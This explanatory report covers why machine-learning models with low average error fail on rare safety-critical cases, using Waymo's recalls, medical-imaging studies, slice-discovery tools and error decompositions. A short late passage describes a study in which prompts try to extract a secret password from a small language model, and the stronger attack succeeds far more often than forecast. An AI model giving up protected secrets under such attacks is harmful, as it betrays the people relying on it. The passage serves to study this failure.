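# Why models fail on rare safety-critical cases despite low average error, and how to find the cause

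## How a low average error can hide dangerous failures

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from examples instead of hand-written rules. Developers usually judge a model by its average error, the share of all inputs it gets wrong, so common kinds of input count for more than rare ones. A model can have a very low average error and still fail most of the time on a small, identifiable part of its inputs. If errors on that part are especially harmful, it is a critical subset, and a few mistakes there can do more harm than thousands elsewhere.

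For a self-driving car, a pedestrian walking a bicycle across a dark road belongs to such a subset. In 2018, an autonomous Uber SUV struck and killed a person doing this in Tempe, Arizona. According to the National Academies report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), the car's perception system switched between classifying the pedestrian as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, which delayed the braking.

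### Training and testing a model

The models in this report are large mathematical functions with adjustable numbers called weights. For example, a model might take a camera image and output the probability that the lane ahead is closed. Training means adjusting the weights until the outputs agree with the right answers on a collection of examples, called the training data.

That requires a measure of how wrong an output is, and this measure is the loss. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer. A model that gave the right answer a probability of 0.9 incurs a loss of about 0.1, and one that gave it only 0.01 incurs a loss of about 4.6. Training looks for weights $w$ that make the average loss over all $n$ training examples small:

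$$L(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_w(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is an input, $y_i$ its right answer, $f_w(x_i)$ the model's output and $\ell$ the loss on that single example.

The gradient of $L$, written $\nabla L$, gives for each weight the rate at which the average loss would rise if that weight grew slightly. A gradient step therefore moves every weight a little way in the opposite direction, $w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla L(w)$, where the small number $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Training repeats this thousands or millions of times. To save computation, each step normally uses a small random batch of examples in place of the whole collection. (If a subset makes up 0.1% of the data, about nine batches of 100 in every ten will contain no example of it.)

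Training is partly random, mainly in the starting values of the weights and the order of the examples. A single number, the random seed, determines all of these random choices. A training run is one complete execution of the training procedure, from starting weights to finished model. Two runs with different seeds produce different weights even when everything else, including the data and the model's size, is the same.

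A model can score well on its training data by memorizing it, so developers hold back some data from the same source and measure the finished model's error on that. This held-out error is a good estimate of how the model will do on more inputs of the same kind, in the same proportions, but it can mislead if the kind of input or the proportions change. The National Academies mention medical models that learned from the images of particular MRI scanners and lost accuracy on images from other machines. Testing on held-out images from the original scanners would not have revealed this problem. Rare inputs are also as uncommon in a test set that mirrors everyday use as they are in everyday use itself.

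### The arithmetic of averages

Suppose that 0.1% of inputs are safety-critical and that a model gets 60% of them wrong. These failures add 0.001 × 0.60 = 0.0006, or 0.06 percentage points, to its average error. If the model also errs on 1% of all other inputs, its average error is 1.059%. A model that made the same errors on the other inputs but none on the critical ones would have an average error of 0.999%. The two models' accuracies would be 98.94% and 99.00%, and few people would guess from those figures that the first model fails on most of the critical cases.

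Even total failure on the subset costs only 0.1 percentage points. A small improvement on ordinary inputs can easily pay for that, and then the average favours the more dangerous model:

| Model | Error on ordinary inputs (99.9% of the total) | Error on the critical subset (0.1%) | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0% | 0% | 0.999% |
| B | 1.0% | 60% | 1.059% |
| C | 0.8% | 100% | 0.899% |

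A developer who picks the model with the lowest held-out error picks C, which is wrong on every critical case.

Only about one in eighteen of model B's mistakes falls in the critical subset. But if a mistake there does a thousand times as much damage as an ordinary one, the subset accounts for over 98% of the damage. A system with model B's error rates that handles a million inputs a day will fail on 600 critical cases daily.

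One correction is to report the worst-group error, the highest error rate among a set of named groups of inputs. It is 60% for model B and 100% for model C, which makes the problem clear. This works only if someone names the group beforehand and the test contains enough examples of it. A test of 10,000 inputs would hold about ten from this subset, so chance alone could change the measured rate substantially.

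Training has the same difficulty because the loss it reduces is also an average. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 on ordinary inputs and 0.01 on the critical subset. It is badly wrong on the subset, but ordinary inputs account for about 96% of the average loss left to reduce.

The figure of 0.1% is realistic for driving. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOD-E2E*, searched 6,391,012 miles of driving logs from the robotaxi company Waymo for rare and difficult situations. An automatic search selected 6,888 miles, about 0.1%, and human reviewers kept roughly a third of those, or 0.03% of the total. That 0.03% covers eleven categories, from debris on the road to cyclists, and construction zones are only one of them. These percentages measure how often something unusual happened, not how often a car drove badly. *WOD-E2E* also criticizes the usual public datasets for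 testing driving systems because they consist mostly of uneventful scenes, so a good score on them leaves rare situations largely untested.

### Waymo's recall of June 2026

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. On 11 April 2026, one of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a freeway construction zone, and five more such events followed on 19 April. The company restricted freeway driving until it had put operational safeguards in place. Then, on 18 May, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane and entered lanes where construction was under way. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, and on 8 June its Safety Board decided to recall 3,871 vehicles, all those able to drive on freeways without a human driver.

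This account comes from *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which the company itself filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. The company mentions no crash in the report, but says that driving at speed in a construction zone makes one more likely.

For the same period, Waymo reports far fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. According to its safety page, its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, with 95% fewer crashes causing a serious injury or worse and 82% fewer causing any injury.

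These numbers are consistent with the recall. The comparison covers only surface streets, because Waymo has driven too few freeway miles for a statistical comparison, so events in freeway construction zones can't affect it. It also counts only crashes, so a car that speeds through a closed lane without hitting anything doesn't change the result. The published 95% reduction corresponds to about 3 serious crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. If freeways had counted and all thirteen events had ended in serious injury, the total would have risen to about 16, and Waymo could still have reported a 72% reduction. To judge the risk of riding through roadworks on a freeway, a passenger would need to know the share of construction zones that the cars handle wrongly, which neither the filing nor the safety page gives.

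The repair was a software update that reached all the affected vehicles between 16 and 29 June. According to the NHTSA filing, the new software recognizes freeway construction zones better, gives them more appropriate priority over other freeway hazards, and slows the car when it detects that the car may be in one. It also responds better to emergency vehicles in those zones. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned construction zones in advance and give remote staff more ways to help a car that enters one. Public freeway rides began to return on 29 July, first in Phoenix, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026).

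### Four explanations

Why would a model that does so well in general fail on a small class of inputs? There are four main explanations.

The first is optimization failure, in which the model could fit the critical subset but training has not achieved that fit. The model then makes mistakes even on the subset's training examples, and more or better-directed training would remove them.

If the model lacks capacity, no setting of its weights fits both the critical subset and the rest of the data. Further training can then reduce errors on the subset only by adding errors elsewhere.

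When a subset has too few training examples, the model fits those examples but does not generalize to new ones. It might perfectly fit thirty daytime pictures of lanes closed off with cones and still miss the cones at night.

Underspecification means that a training procedure can produce many models that have equal held-out error but behave differently on other inputs. For example, two driving models whose training differed only in the random seed might score the same on every standard test, yet one might drive into a closed lane that the other avoids.

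The public record does not establish which of the four causes, if any, affected Waymo's cars. The recall form's field for describing the cause is blank in both the version NHTSA received on 17 June and the amended version of 2 July. According to the filing's description of the defect, the cars entered construction zones because the system put too much weight on avoiding other dangers on the freeway, did not recognize the construction zone, or both. Any of the four causes could explain a failure of recognition. A wrong priority could also come from training, but it could equally come from a rule that an engineer wrote, in which case none of the four applies. The list of changes does not identify the cause either, since better recognition might result from new training data, a larger network, longer training or a hand-written check.

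### Why the cause matters for the repair

Longer training and reweighting are both sensible responses to an optimization failure. Reweighting multiplies the training loss of chosen examples so that rare ones count for more. A capacity limit calls for a larger model, and data scarcity calls for more examples of the critical subset. Developers can address underspecification by adding constraints that rule out the unwanted behaviour, or by comparing finished models on a stress test, which evaluates one required behaviour that held-out error does not measure.

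Using one of these fixes against the wrong cause can be expensive. A larger model costs more to train and run. If the smaller one already got all its training examples of closed lanes right, lack of capacity was not why it missed new ones. Collecting rare examples is also slow. At the rate Xu and colleagues found, getting a thousand miles of usable long-tail driving takes more than three million miles of logs. That effort may achieve little if training was stopping too early on the examples already collected.

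The wrong fix can also make the model worse. If there are too few rare examples, longer training may only make the model memorize them more closely, and its error on new ones can rise. If the model is at its capacity limit, extra constraints leave it less freedom to fit the data, and extra rare examples take capacity away from common ones.

Another Waymo recall shows how hard it can be to know whether a repair has worked. In the autumn of 2025 Waymo's cars were passing stopped school buses. The company updated the software on 17 November and said it believed the cars now did better than human drivers in such situations. The school district in Austin, Texas, told the regulator of five more incidents in November after Waymo had reported making updates, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). A year later the regulator opened an inquiry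 into whether the fix had worked. Most of the reported incidents came after the date of the fix, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, an entry in a public register of robot incidents. But that count includes nearly a year of driving after the fix, so it does not show that Waymo misjudged the cause, or even that the cars failed to improve.

At least one of the later incidents had a cause partly outside the software. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked a remote human assistant whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were out, according to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

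## Checking that the failure is real

All four explanations apply only if the model really does fail on the critical subset. Sometimes it only appears to, because it did badly by chance on a small test or because the answer key has mistakes. It makes sense to check for these problems first, since that usually takes far less work than retraining. But someone has to find the subset before testing it, and often no label marks it.

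### Subsets that nobody has labelled

A single label tends to cover cases that differ in important ways. For example, X-rays labelled "lung cancer" may show solid or partly solid tumours, at the centre of the lung or near its edge. Unrecognized subsets like these can affect both a model's training and its test results. Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues call them hidden stratification in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2020).

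Their most alarming example concerns pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. They examined an existing model trained on CXR-14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. A radiologist reviewed the model's mistakes and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no chest drain, the tube doctors commonly insert to treat the condition. The radiologist then recorded which collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain, and about 80% did.

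The team measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model scores a random X-ray with the condition higher than a random one without it. Guessing gives 0.5. The model's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without. It did worst on the patients who most needed it, since an untreated collapsed lung can kill. The model had probably learned to rely partly on the drain. Small untreated collapses are also hard to see, as the team points out, so the drain may not explain the whole gap.

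This kind of error audit depends on someone noticing a pattern. Alternatively, experts can list the important subsets beforehand and label the test data accordingly. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did this for a model that detects hip fractures. The model found 98.1% of 643 fractures overall, but 91.1% of the 81 in one uncommon location and 90.0% of the 38 that a radiologist considered subtle. A list like this can't include a subset that nobody thought of. According to *Beyond Metadata* (2026), clinically relevant failures still do not always correspond to the patient and scanner records that developers have.

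If a class is divided into enough groups, a model will do worse on some of them by chance. To measure this effect, the team used CIFAR-100, a set of 60,000 small everyday images with 20 broad classes, each made up of five narrower ones. They trained a model using only the broad labels. In the worst cases, its accuracy on a narrow class was more than 30 percentage points below its accuracy on the broad class. They then shuffled the narrow labels within each broad class, which made the groups meaningless. The variance between groups fell by 66% on average, so chance could explain only about a third of the original variance.

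Hidden stratification is not inevitable. *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, a study on the website of the medical AI company Harrison.ai, reports that a comprehensively trained model detected simple pneumothorax with an AUC of 0.981 and did not perform meaningfully worse on any subgroup examined than overall.

### Searching for subsets automatically

Expert review is slow, so researchers have tried to automate the search. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues grouped test images by the numbers a model computes just before its final answer, then compared the groups' error rates. This worked well for collapsed lungs, where 17% of the high-error group had drains, compared with 84% of the low-error group. It barely separated the known subsets in MURA, a collection of bone X-rays.

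*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) developed the idea into a three-step method. It needs labelled test examples and the model's answers to them, but no access to the model's internals.

1. **Embed.** A separate network converts each input into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar inputs get similar lists. For photographs Domino uses CLIP, a network trained on images with captions, which can place pictures and phrases in the same space.
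2. **Slice.** An algorithm sorts the examples into groups that have similar embeddings, the same right answers and the same model answers. A group might consist of pictures of empty sky in which a bird detector wrongly reports a bird.
3. **Describe.** Domino averages the embeddings in a group and subtracts the average for the group's most common class. It then picks the phrase, from a list of thousands, whose embedding best matches what is left.

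In the second step, the algorithm looks for groups that make the following quantity as large as possible:

$$\sum_i \log \sum_j P(S_j)\,P(z_i \mid S_j)\,P(y_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}\,P(\hat y_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}$$

Here $S_j$ indicates membership in group $j$, $z_i$ is the embedding of example $i$, $y_i$ is its correct answer and $\hat y_i$ is the model's answer. A larger $\gamma$ puts more weight on grouping examples where the model makes the same kind of mistake, and less on grouping examples that look alike.

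Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino in 1,235 settings where they knew which subset it should find. It found 36% of them, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. Its developers warn that such tools could give users a false sense of security. In *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (2022), Plumb, Johnson and colleagues deliberately trained models to fail on certain kinds of photograph. Domino found 38% of these weaknesses, and their own method, PlaneSpot, found 48%. Methods of this kind did worse when a model had several weaknesses or when a weakness was narrowly defined, as critical subsets often are.

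A search for errors can also produce false alarms. Suppose, as Plumb and colleagues do, that a model is right on 90% of pictures of zebras with people. The search might return only the other 10%. Every picture in that group would show a zebra with people, and the model would be wrong on all of them, so someone looking only at that group could wrongly conclude that the model usually fails on such pictures.

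In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed groups of images to 15 computer science students and asked them to describe where the model was failing. The researchers then collected more images that fitted each description, and counted the description as correct if the model's accuracy on those images was at least 20 percentage points below normal. Of the descriptions based on groups from two grouping methods, Domino and PlaneSpot, 73% and 49% respectively were correct, compared with 35% of those based on a random selection of mistakes. Only Domino's advantage over the random selection was statistically significant. A group's coherence did not predict whether its description was correct. Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of a group's 20 images were correct 60% of the time, about the same as for all groups from the two methods.

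Johnson and colleagues' check is worth copying. They wrote down a description of the cases where the model seemed to fail, gathered examples that fit it whether or not the model got them right, and measured the error again. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) presents a tool for gathering the examples, which aims to find every one relevant to a given description.

Newer discovery methods have improved but still produce false alarms. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) works with models that first predict named concepts, such as "dark skin", and then derive their answer from them. It groups mistakes by the concepts the model got wrong, which ties the description more closely to the cause. Konforti and colleagues acknowledge that some groups are just noise, and rank them so that developers can start with the most consistent. The choice of embedding also limits what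 a search can find. Training encourages a network to ignore irrelevant variation, so a search of the network's own embeddings may overlook failures caused by how a scanner took the image, as *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) argues.

### How much a small test can prove

Once the subset has a definition, the next step is to count failures on fresh examples of it. The observed rate is only an estimate. A 95% confidence interval is a range around it, calculated so that about 95 in 100 repetitions of the test would produce a range containing the true rate. For $n$ cases and an observed failure rate $\hat p$, the usual approximation is

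$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

This works poorly when there are only a few failures, where an exact calculation from the binomial distribution is better. The intervals below are exact:

| Failures in the test | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | 60% | 26% to 88% |
| 600 of 1,000 | 60% | 57% to 63% |
| 4 of 38 | 11% | 3% to 25% |
| 0 of 192 | 0% | 0% to 1.6% (upper bound only) |

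The first row is roughly what a developer would see after testing model B, from the previous section, on 10,000 everyday inputs. The third row corresponds to the subtle hip fractures, of which the model missed about four. The model missed 1.9% of all fractures, so its weakness on subtle ones is probably real, but its miss rate on them could be anywhere from slightly above average to 13 times the average.

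The last row also comes from the hip study, in which the model missed none of 192 moderately displaced fractures. The approximate formula would give an interval of zero width here, as if the test had proved the model perfect. A better question is how high the true failure rate $p$ could be before a clean result became surprising. The chance of no failures in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives

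$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

because $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. So 3,000 clean trials put an upper 95% bound of 0.1% on the failure rate. A single failure among the 3,000 would raise the bound to about 0.16%.

The trials have to come from the subset. If it makes up 0.1% of inputs, collecting 3,000 cases at random would take about three million inputs, so test designers need to plan how to collect them. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* calls for test sets that mark out relevant subsets, and describes results on subsets as an important requirement for approval by the FDA, the US medical regulator. The trials must also be independent, and 3,000 video frames from one construction zone are closer to one trial than to 3,000. The bound applies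 only to the trained model that was tested, since another training run may produce a model that behaves differently.

The more subsets a developer tests, the more likely it is that at least one will look like a failure by chance. If $m$ subsets with no real failure each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1-(1-0.05)^m$, which is 92% for 50 subsets. *Context-Aware Testing* (2024) notes that a stricter threshold reduces these false alarms but makes real failures easier to miss. A developer can keep the number of tests small by using half of the data to find suspicious subsets and the other half to test only the most suspicious ones.

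Estimating a very low failure rate takes far more data than bounding it. By the rule above, 300,000 trials without a failure would show that a model fails less than once in 100,000. Measuring a rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error of a tenth of its value takes about ten million trials, as Kim, Gu and colleagues calculate in a 2026 project on the reliability of language models. Because failures were not spread evenly across inputs, they were able to cut the number of trials needed by a factor of up to 156 by concentrating the tests on failure-prone inputs. On one type of arithmetic word problem, for example, about 82% of the failures of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite came from particular input values, such as those that required multiplying 35 by 43.

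### When the labels are wrong

Wrong labels can make a model appear to fail, and running more trials won't fix this. If 10% of the labels in a subset are wrong, a perfect model will appear to fail on 10% of it. Labeling mistakes often cluster in cases that people find difficult, so they can look just like a weakness in the model. An automatic search for weaknesses may well pick them out. Eyuboglu and colleagues included subsets with unusually many wrong labels among the targets that Domino was supposed to find.

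Labels can be badly wrong, as in the MURA dataset of bone X-rays. Radiologists had labeled each case normal or abnormal during their ordinary work. When another radiologist reviewed the images, 92% of the fractures had been labeled abnormal, but only 60% of the cases of degenerative joint disease had. A model that recognized every case of joint disease would therefore appear to be wrong on 40% of them. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues suspect that radiologists often leave out findings that matter little for the patient.

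Wrong labels in the training data, by contrast, can cause a real failure. In a CIFAR-100 experiment, the same team gave random wrong labels to a quarter of the training images of mountains. Accuracy on mountains fell from 90% to 73%, while accuracy on the broad class that contained them fell only from 87% to 82%. A developer who finds bad labels in the test set should therefore check the training set too.

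An audit begins with a random sample from the subset, which must include cases the model apparently got right. Two or more experts label each case independently, without seeing the original label or the model's answer, and then settle their disagreements. Suppose the sample contains 200 cases and the model disagrees with the original label on 30. The experts agree with the model on 18 of these, which leaves 12 errors. If they also find five cases among the other 170 where the model and the label were both wrong, the true count is 17, or 8.5%. Reviewing only the 30 disagreements would have given 6%. Where the experts cannot agree after discussion, the image may not contain enough information to determine the label, and some of the remaining error may be irreducible noise.

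### Failures too rare to appear in a test

Some failures are too rare to count in any test of practical size, yet likely to happen once a system has handled millions of inputs. A test in which the model never fails still contains information about these failures if it records how close the model came to failing.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used this idea to predict harmful answers from language models. A model's answer to a given query can vary, so each query has some probability $p$ of producing the harmful behaviour, even if it didn't do so in the test. The researchers calculated this probability from the model's own output probabilities, or estimated it by asking the same question many times. They then converted it to a score:

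$$\psi = -\log(-\log p)$$

Let $S(\psi)$ be the share of queries that score above $\psi$. Under fairly general conditions, the logarithm of this share falls in roughly a straight line at the highest scores, so $\log S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b$. Jones and colleagues fitted the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extended it. The score that only one query in $n$ should exceed is then

$$\psi_n = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}$$

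Suppose the line implies that the worst query in 100 has a 0.1% chance of producing a harmful answer, and the worst in 1,000 a 1% chance. Between these two points, $-\log p$ falls from 6.9 to 4.6, a factor of 1.5. Dividing by 1.5 twice more gives 2.05, so the worst query in 100,000 should have a chance of about 13%.

The researchers generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and used small samples of them to predict the worst query in much larger samples. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth in 86% of cases. Across all sample sizes, their forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. These results cover deployments up to about a thousand times larger than the test,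 with the same kind of queries in both. Drivers and users may well meet new kinds of situation, which the method does not account for.

*Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) derives the forecast's error mathematically. Fitting a line to a few top scores tends to produce an overestimate, and its size depends mainly on how many scores the line uses and how much larger the deployment is than the test. For almost any realistic choice of the two, the forecast errs on the safe side. The shape of the distribution can increase this bias or partly cancel it.

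The forecast is too low when the test set misses a rare kind of input on which the model does much worse. The ten highest scores then all come from ordinary inputs, so the line doesn't reflect the failures that matter. Schwarzer and Niekum built such a case with a small language model told to keep a password secret. Most prompts were moderately difficult attempts to extract it, and a few came from a much stronger attack. In one illustration, the forecast implied that the worst of about 2,000 prompts would have a 35% chance of making the model reveal the password, but the actual figure was 93%. Further training to make failures predictable reduced the forecast error considerably, though both of their experiments were small and used artificial mixtures of common and rare cases.

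A critical subset can easily be rare in this sense. If it makes up 0.1% of inputs, a random test of 1,000 inputs has a 37% chance of including none of it. A forecast for freeway construction zones should therefore start from a test made up of construction zones, because near-failures on open road may not help predict failures in them.

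## Splitting the error on a subset into its sources

A failure that persists on fresh examples with correct labels is real, but the error rate alone is not enough to identify the cause. Statisticians often split a model's error into noise, bias and variance. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) used this split in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* to find out why a model makes more mistakes on one group of people than on another. The same split works for any subset a developer can define.

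### Noise, bias and variance

The split describes a training procedure rather than one finished model. Imagine repeating the procedure many times, each time with a new training set of the same size from the same source. For any input $x$, the main prediction is the most common answer among the resulting models. The optimal prediction is the answer most likely to be right, given everything in the input. Chen and colleagues took their definitions of the three terms from Domingos, in *A Unified Bias-Variance Decomposition*, which dates from 2000:

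- Noise, $N(x)$, is the probability that the right answer differs from the optimal prediction.
- Bias, $B(x)$, is 1 if the main prediction differs from the optimal prediction and 0 if it does not.
- Variance, $V(x)$, is the share of models whose answer differs from the main prediction.

When there are two possible answers, the expected error on an input is

$$\text{error}(x) = (2p-1)\,N(x) + B(x) \pm V(x)$$

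where $p$ is the share of models that give the optimal prediction. Variance counts as positive where the main prediction is optimal and negative where it is not. Averaging each term over the subset gives the subset's noise, bias and variance, which add up to its error.

Suppose that ten models, each trained on a different sample of data, must say whether a lane is closed. The critical subset contains three kinds of picture:

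| Picture | Share of subset | Lane really closed | Models answering "closed" | Noise term | Bias term | Variance term | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cones by day | 50% | always | 9 of 10 | 0 | 0 | +0.10 | 10% |
| Cones at night | 30% | always | 2 of 10 | 0 | 1 | −0.20 | 80% |
| Lane hidden by glare | 20% | 80% of the time | 9 of 10 | 0.16 | 0 | +0.10 | 26% |
| Whole subset | 100% | | | 0.032 | 0.300 | 0.010 | 34.2% |

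Bias accounts for 30 of the 34.2 percentage points of error, all of it from the night pictures. The glare pictures contribute irreducible noise, because no model can tell from them whether the lane is closed. Some error will therefore remain however the model is trained. The noise is irreducible only for these inputs, and a second camera or a radar might provide the missing information.

Variance lowers the error on the night pictures from 100% to 80%. The usual answer is wrong and there are only two possible answers, so the two models that differ from the usual answer must be right. With more than two possible answers, a model can differ from the usual answer and still be wrong, so the benefit tends to shrink, as Domingos showed.

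The variance total is therefore a poor measure of how much the models disagree. In the example, they differ from the main prediction on 13% of cases, yet variance adds only one point to the error, because these differences reduce the error at night and so offset most of the increase elsewhere. A majority vote among the ten models would remove all the variance but only lower the subset's error from 34.2% to 34.0%, because it would get every daytime picture right and every night picture wrong. *Bias Plus Variance Decomposition for Zero-One Loss Functions* uses a different split that avoids negative variance.

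To compare two groups, Chen and colleagues subtract one group's terms from the other's:

$$\text{gap} = \big|(\bar N_0-\bar N_1)+(\bar B_0-\bar B_1)+(\bar V_0-\bar V_1)\big|$$

They recommend a more flexible type of model for a difference in bias and more examples for a difference in variance. If the noise differs, no model can equalize the error rates without new information or extra bias or variance. Adding bias or variance usually means the model does worse than it could on the group with less noise.

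### Estimating the terms

Variance is the easiest term to measure, since it only requires retraining. *Feature-Weighted Maximum Representative Subsampling* (2026) splits the data in half, draws 50 training sets from one half and tests all 50 models on the other. Bias and noise are harder to measure because nobody knows the optimal prediction. This method, like many others, compares the main prediction with the recorded label instead, so its bias estimate includes any noise. The expert audit described earlier can roughly estimate the noise if the experts see only the model's inputs.

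Comparing two models on the same group avoids part of this problem. With squared error, the noise is the same for both models, so it cancels out when one error is subtracted from the other. With right-or-wrong scoring, it cancels only approximately, because the factor $2p-1$ depends on the model. If all ten models had answered "closed" on the glare pictures, the noise term would have been 0.20 instead of 0.16.

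Some audit tools define bias and variance differently. *FairTree* (Debelak, 2026) presents a method that searches for subgroups on which a single trained model does worse, and attributes the difference to bias or variance. In that method, variance means how widely the model's errors are spread across the people in a subgroup. An essay-scoring model could have high variance in this sense for non-native speakers even if retraining changed no essay's score.

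### Learning curves for each group

If more data would cure a failure, the error on the subset should fall as the training set grows. Chen and colleagues train on larger and larger portions of the data and fit a curve to each group's error:

$$\text{error}_a(n) = \alpha_a n^{-\beta_a} + \delta_a$$

Here $n$ is the number of training examples from group $a$, $\alpha_a$ sets the size of the error that more data can remove, and $\beta_a$ sets how fast that error shrinks as $n$ grows. The intercept $\delta_a$ is the error that would remain with unlimited data, which is the noise plus any bias that more data does not remove. A high intercept therefore rules out data scarcity as the whole explanation, but it does not show whether the remaining error comes from the model or the inputs.

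Unfortunately, very different intercepts can fit the same measurements. Compare the curve $n^{-0.3}$, whose intercept is zero, with $1.571\,n^{-0.3904} + 0.02$, whose intercept is 2%:

| Training examples | Error, intercept 0 | Error, intercept 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12.6% | 12.6% |
| 3,000 | 9.1% | 8.9% |
| 10,000 | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| 100,000 | 3.2% | 3.8% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 2.0% |

A developer with 10,000 examples would have to distinguish an error rate of 9.1% from one of 8.9% at the midpoint, but on a test of 1,000 cases, the standard error of each measurement would be about 0.9 points. Chen and colleagues found the same difficulty with artificial data whose true noise they knew. Learning curves are more reliable for predicting the effect of doubling the data than for predicting where the error will level off.

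### Income, intensive care and book reviews

Chen and colleagues tried the method on three real datasets. In the first, a random forest (a large collection of decision trees that vote) used 32,561 census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. It missed 44.8% of the women who earned that much and 38.8% of the men. The gap between these two false negative rates fell by 40% as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people, so a good part of it came from too little data. Extrapolating the fitted curves to unlimited data gives a gap of about 4 percentage points.

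The same model wrongly predicted a high income for 11.1% of the lower-earning men and 3.3% of the lower-earning women. The curves suggested that this gap of about 8 points would remain even with unlimited data. One possible reason is that men's incomes are harder to predict from the census answers. A nearest-neighbour method, which checks how often similar people have different outcomes, put the noise at 10% to 19% for men and 4% to 7% for women. Another standard method put it at no more than 4.0% for men and 2.7% for women. Both methods gave higher bounds for men, but the two sets of bounds cannot both be right, so the size of the noise remains unknown.

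Chen and colleagues also looked for the groups with the widest gap. Among executives and managers, the model missed 41.2% of the high-earning women and 15.7% of the high-earning men. They suggest that the census variables may explain managers' pay better for men than for women. If so, dividing managerial jobs into finer categories could help more than adding records.

The second study used logistic regression, which adds up a fixed weight for each word, to predict from doctors' and nurses' notes which of 25,879 intensive-care patients would die in hospital. Among patients whose notes suggested cancer, the model's error ranged from 0.12 for Hispanic patients to 0.30 for those whose ethnicity was recorded as "other". More training data did not reduce the error for every group of cancer patients, so the researchers recommended collecting other information, such as laboratory results.

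That advice assumes that the notes lack the necessary information. A flat learning curve could equally mean that the model, a sum of word weights, is too simple. Trying a more flexible model on the same notes would take much less effort than collecting new measurements. Chance may also have widened the range, since cancer was one of the five topics, out of 50, on which the groups' error rates differed most, and the whole dataset contained only 832 Hispanic patients.

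The third study predicted the star rating of 13,244 book reviews from their text. Only 18% of the reviews were of books by women, and the mean squared error was 0.358 for those and 0.224 for books by men. The intercepts of the fitted curves were 0.0013 and 0.0011, which suggested that the gap did not come from noise. Taken literally, these intercepts mean that a model with enough data could predict a rating to within about 0.03 stars, which is hard to believe. A second experiment gives better evidence. The researchers kept the number of reviews of men's books at 1,939 and raised the number for women's books from a tenth of that to 1,939. The error on women's books fell far below the error on men's. Enlarging the training set without changing its mix had reduced both errors but had not closed the gap.

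### Approximation, estimation and optimization

Noise, bias and variance leave out the question of whether training finished its job. In 2007, Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, proposed a split that includes it. It compares four models: the best possible one, $f^*$; the best one that the chosen type and size of model can express, $f^*_F$; the one with the lowest loss on the training data, $f_n$; and the one that training actually returns, $\tilde f_n$. With $E$ for the average error on new inputs,

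$$E(\tilde f_n)-E(f^*) = \underbrace{E(f^*_F)-E(f^*)}_{\text{approximation}} + \underbrace{E(f_n)-E(f^*_F)}_{\text{estimation}} + \underbrace{E(\tilde f_n)-E(f_n)}_{\text{optimization}}$$

Bottou and Bousquet average each term over possible training sets. Approximation error reflects limited capacity, estimation error reflects limited data, and optimization error reflects incomplete training. These correspond closely to three of the four explanations for failures on rare cases. When computing time is the limit, a developer may get a lower average error by accepting some optimization error and processing more examples.

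On a subset, the terms are harder to interpret, because $f^*_F$ is the best model for the average and may be terrible on the subset. The earlier models A, B and C illustrate the problem. They got 0%, 60% and 100% of the critical subset wrong, yet C had the lowest average error. Suppose that these are the only models the system can express, that a perfect model exists outside this family, that A happens to fit the training data best, and that training stops early and returns B:

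| Term | Comparison | Effect on average error | Effect on error in the critical subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximation | perfect model to C | +0.899 points | +100 points |
| Estimation | C to A | +0.100 points | −100 points |
| Optimization | A to B | +0.060 points | +60 points |
| Total | perfect model to B | 1.059% | 60% |

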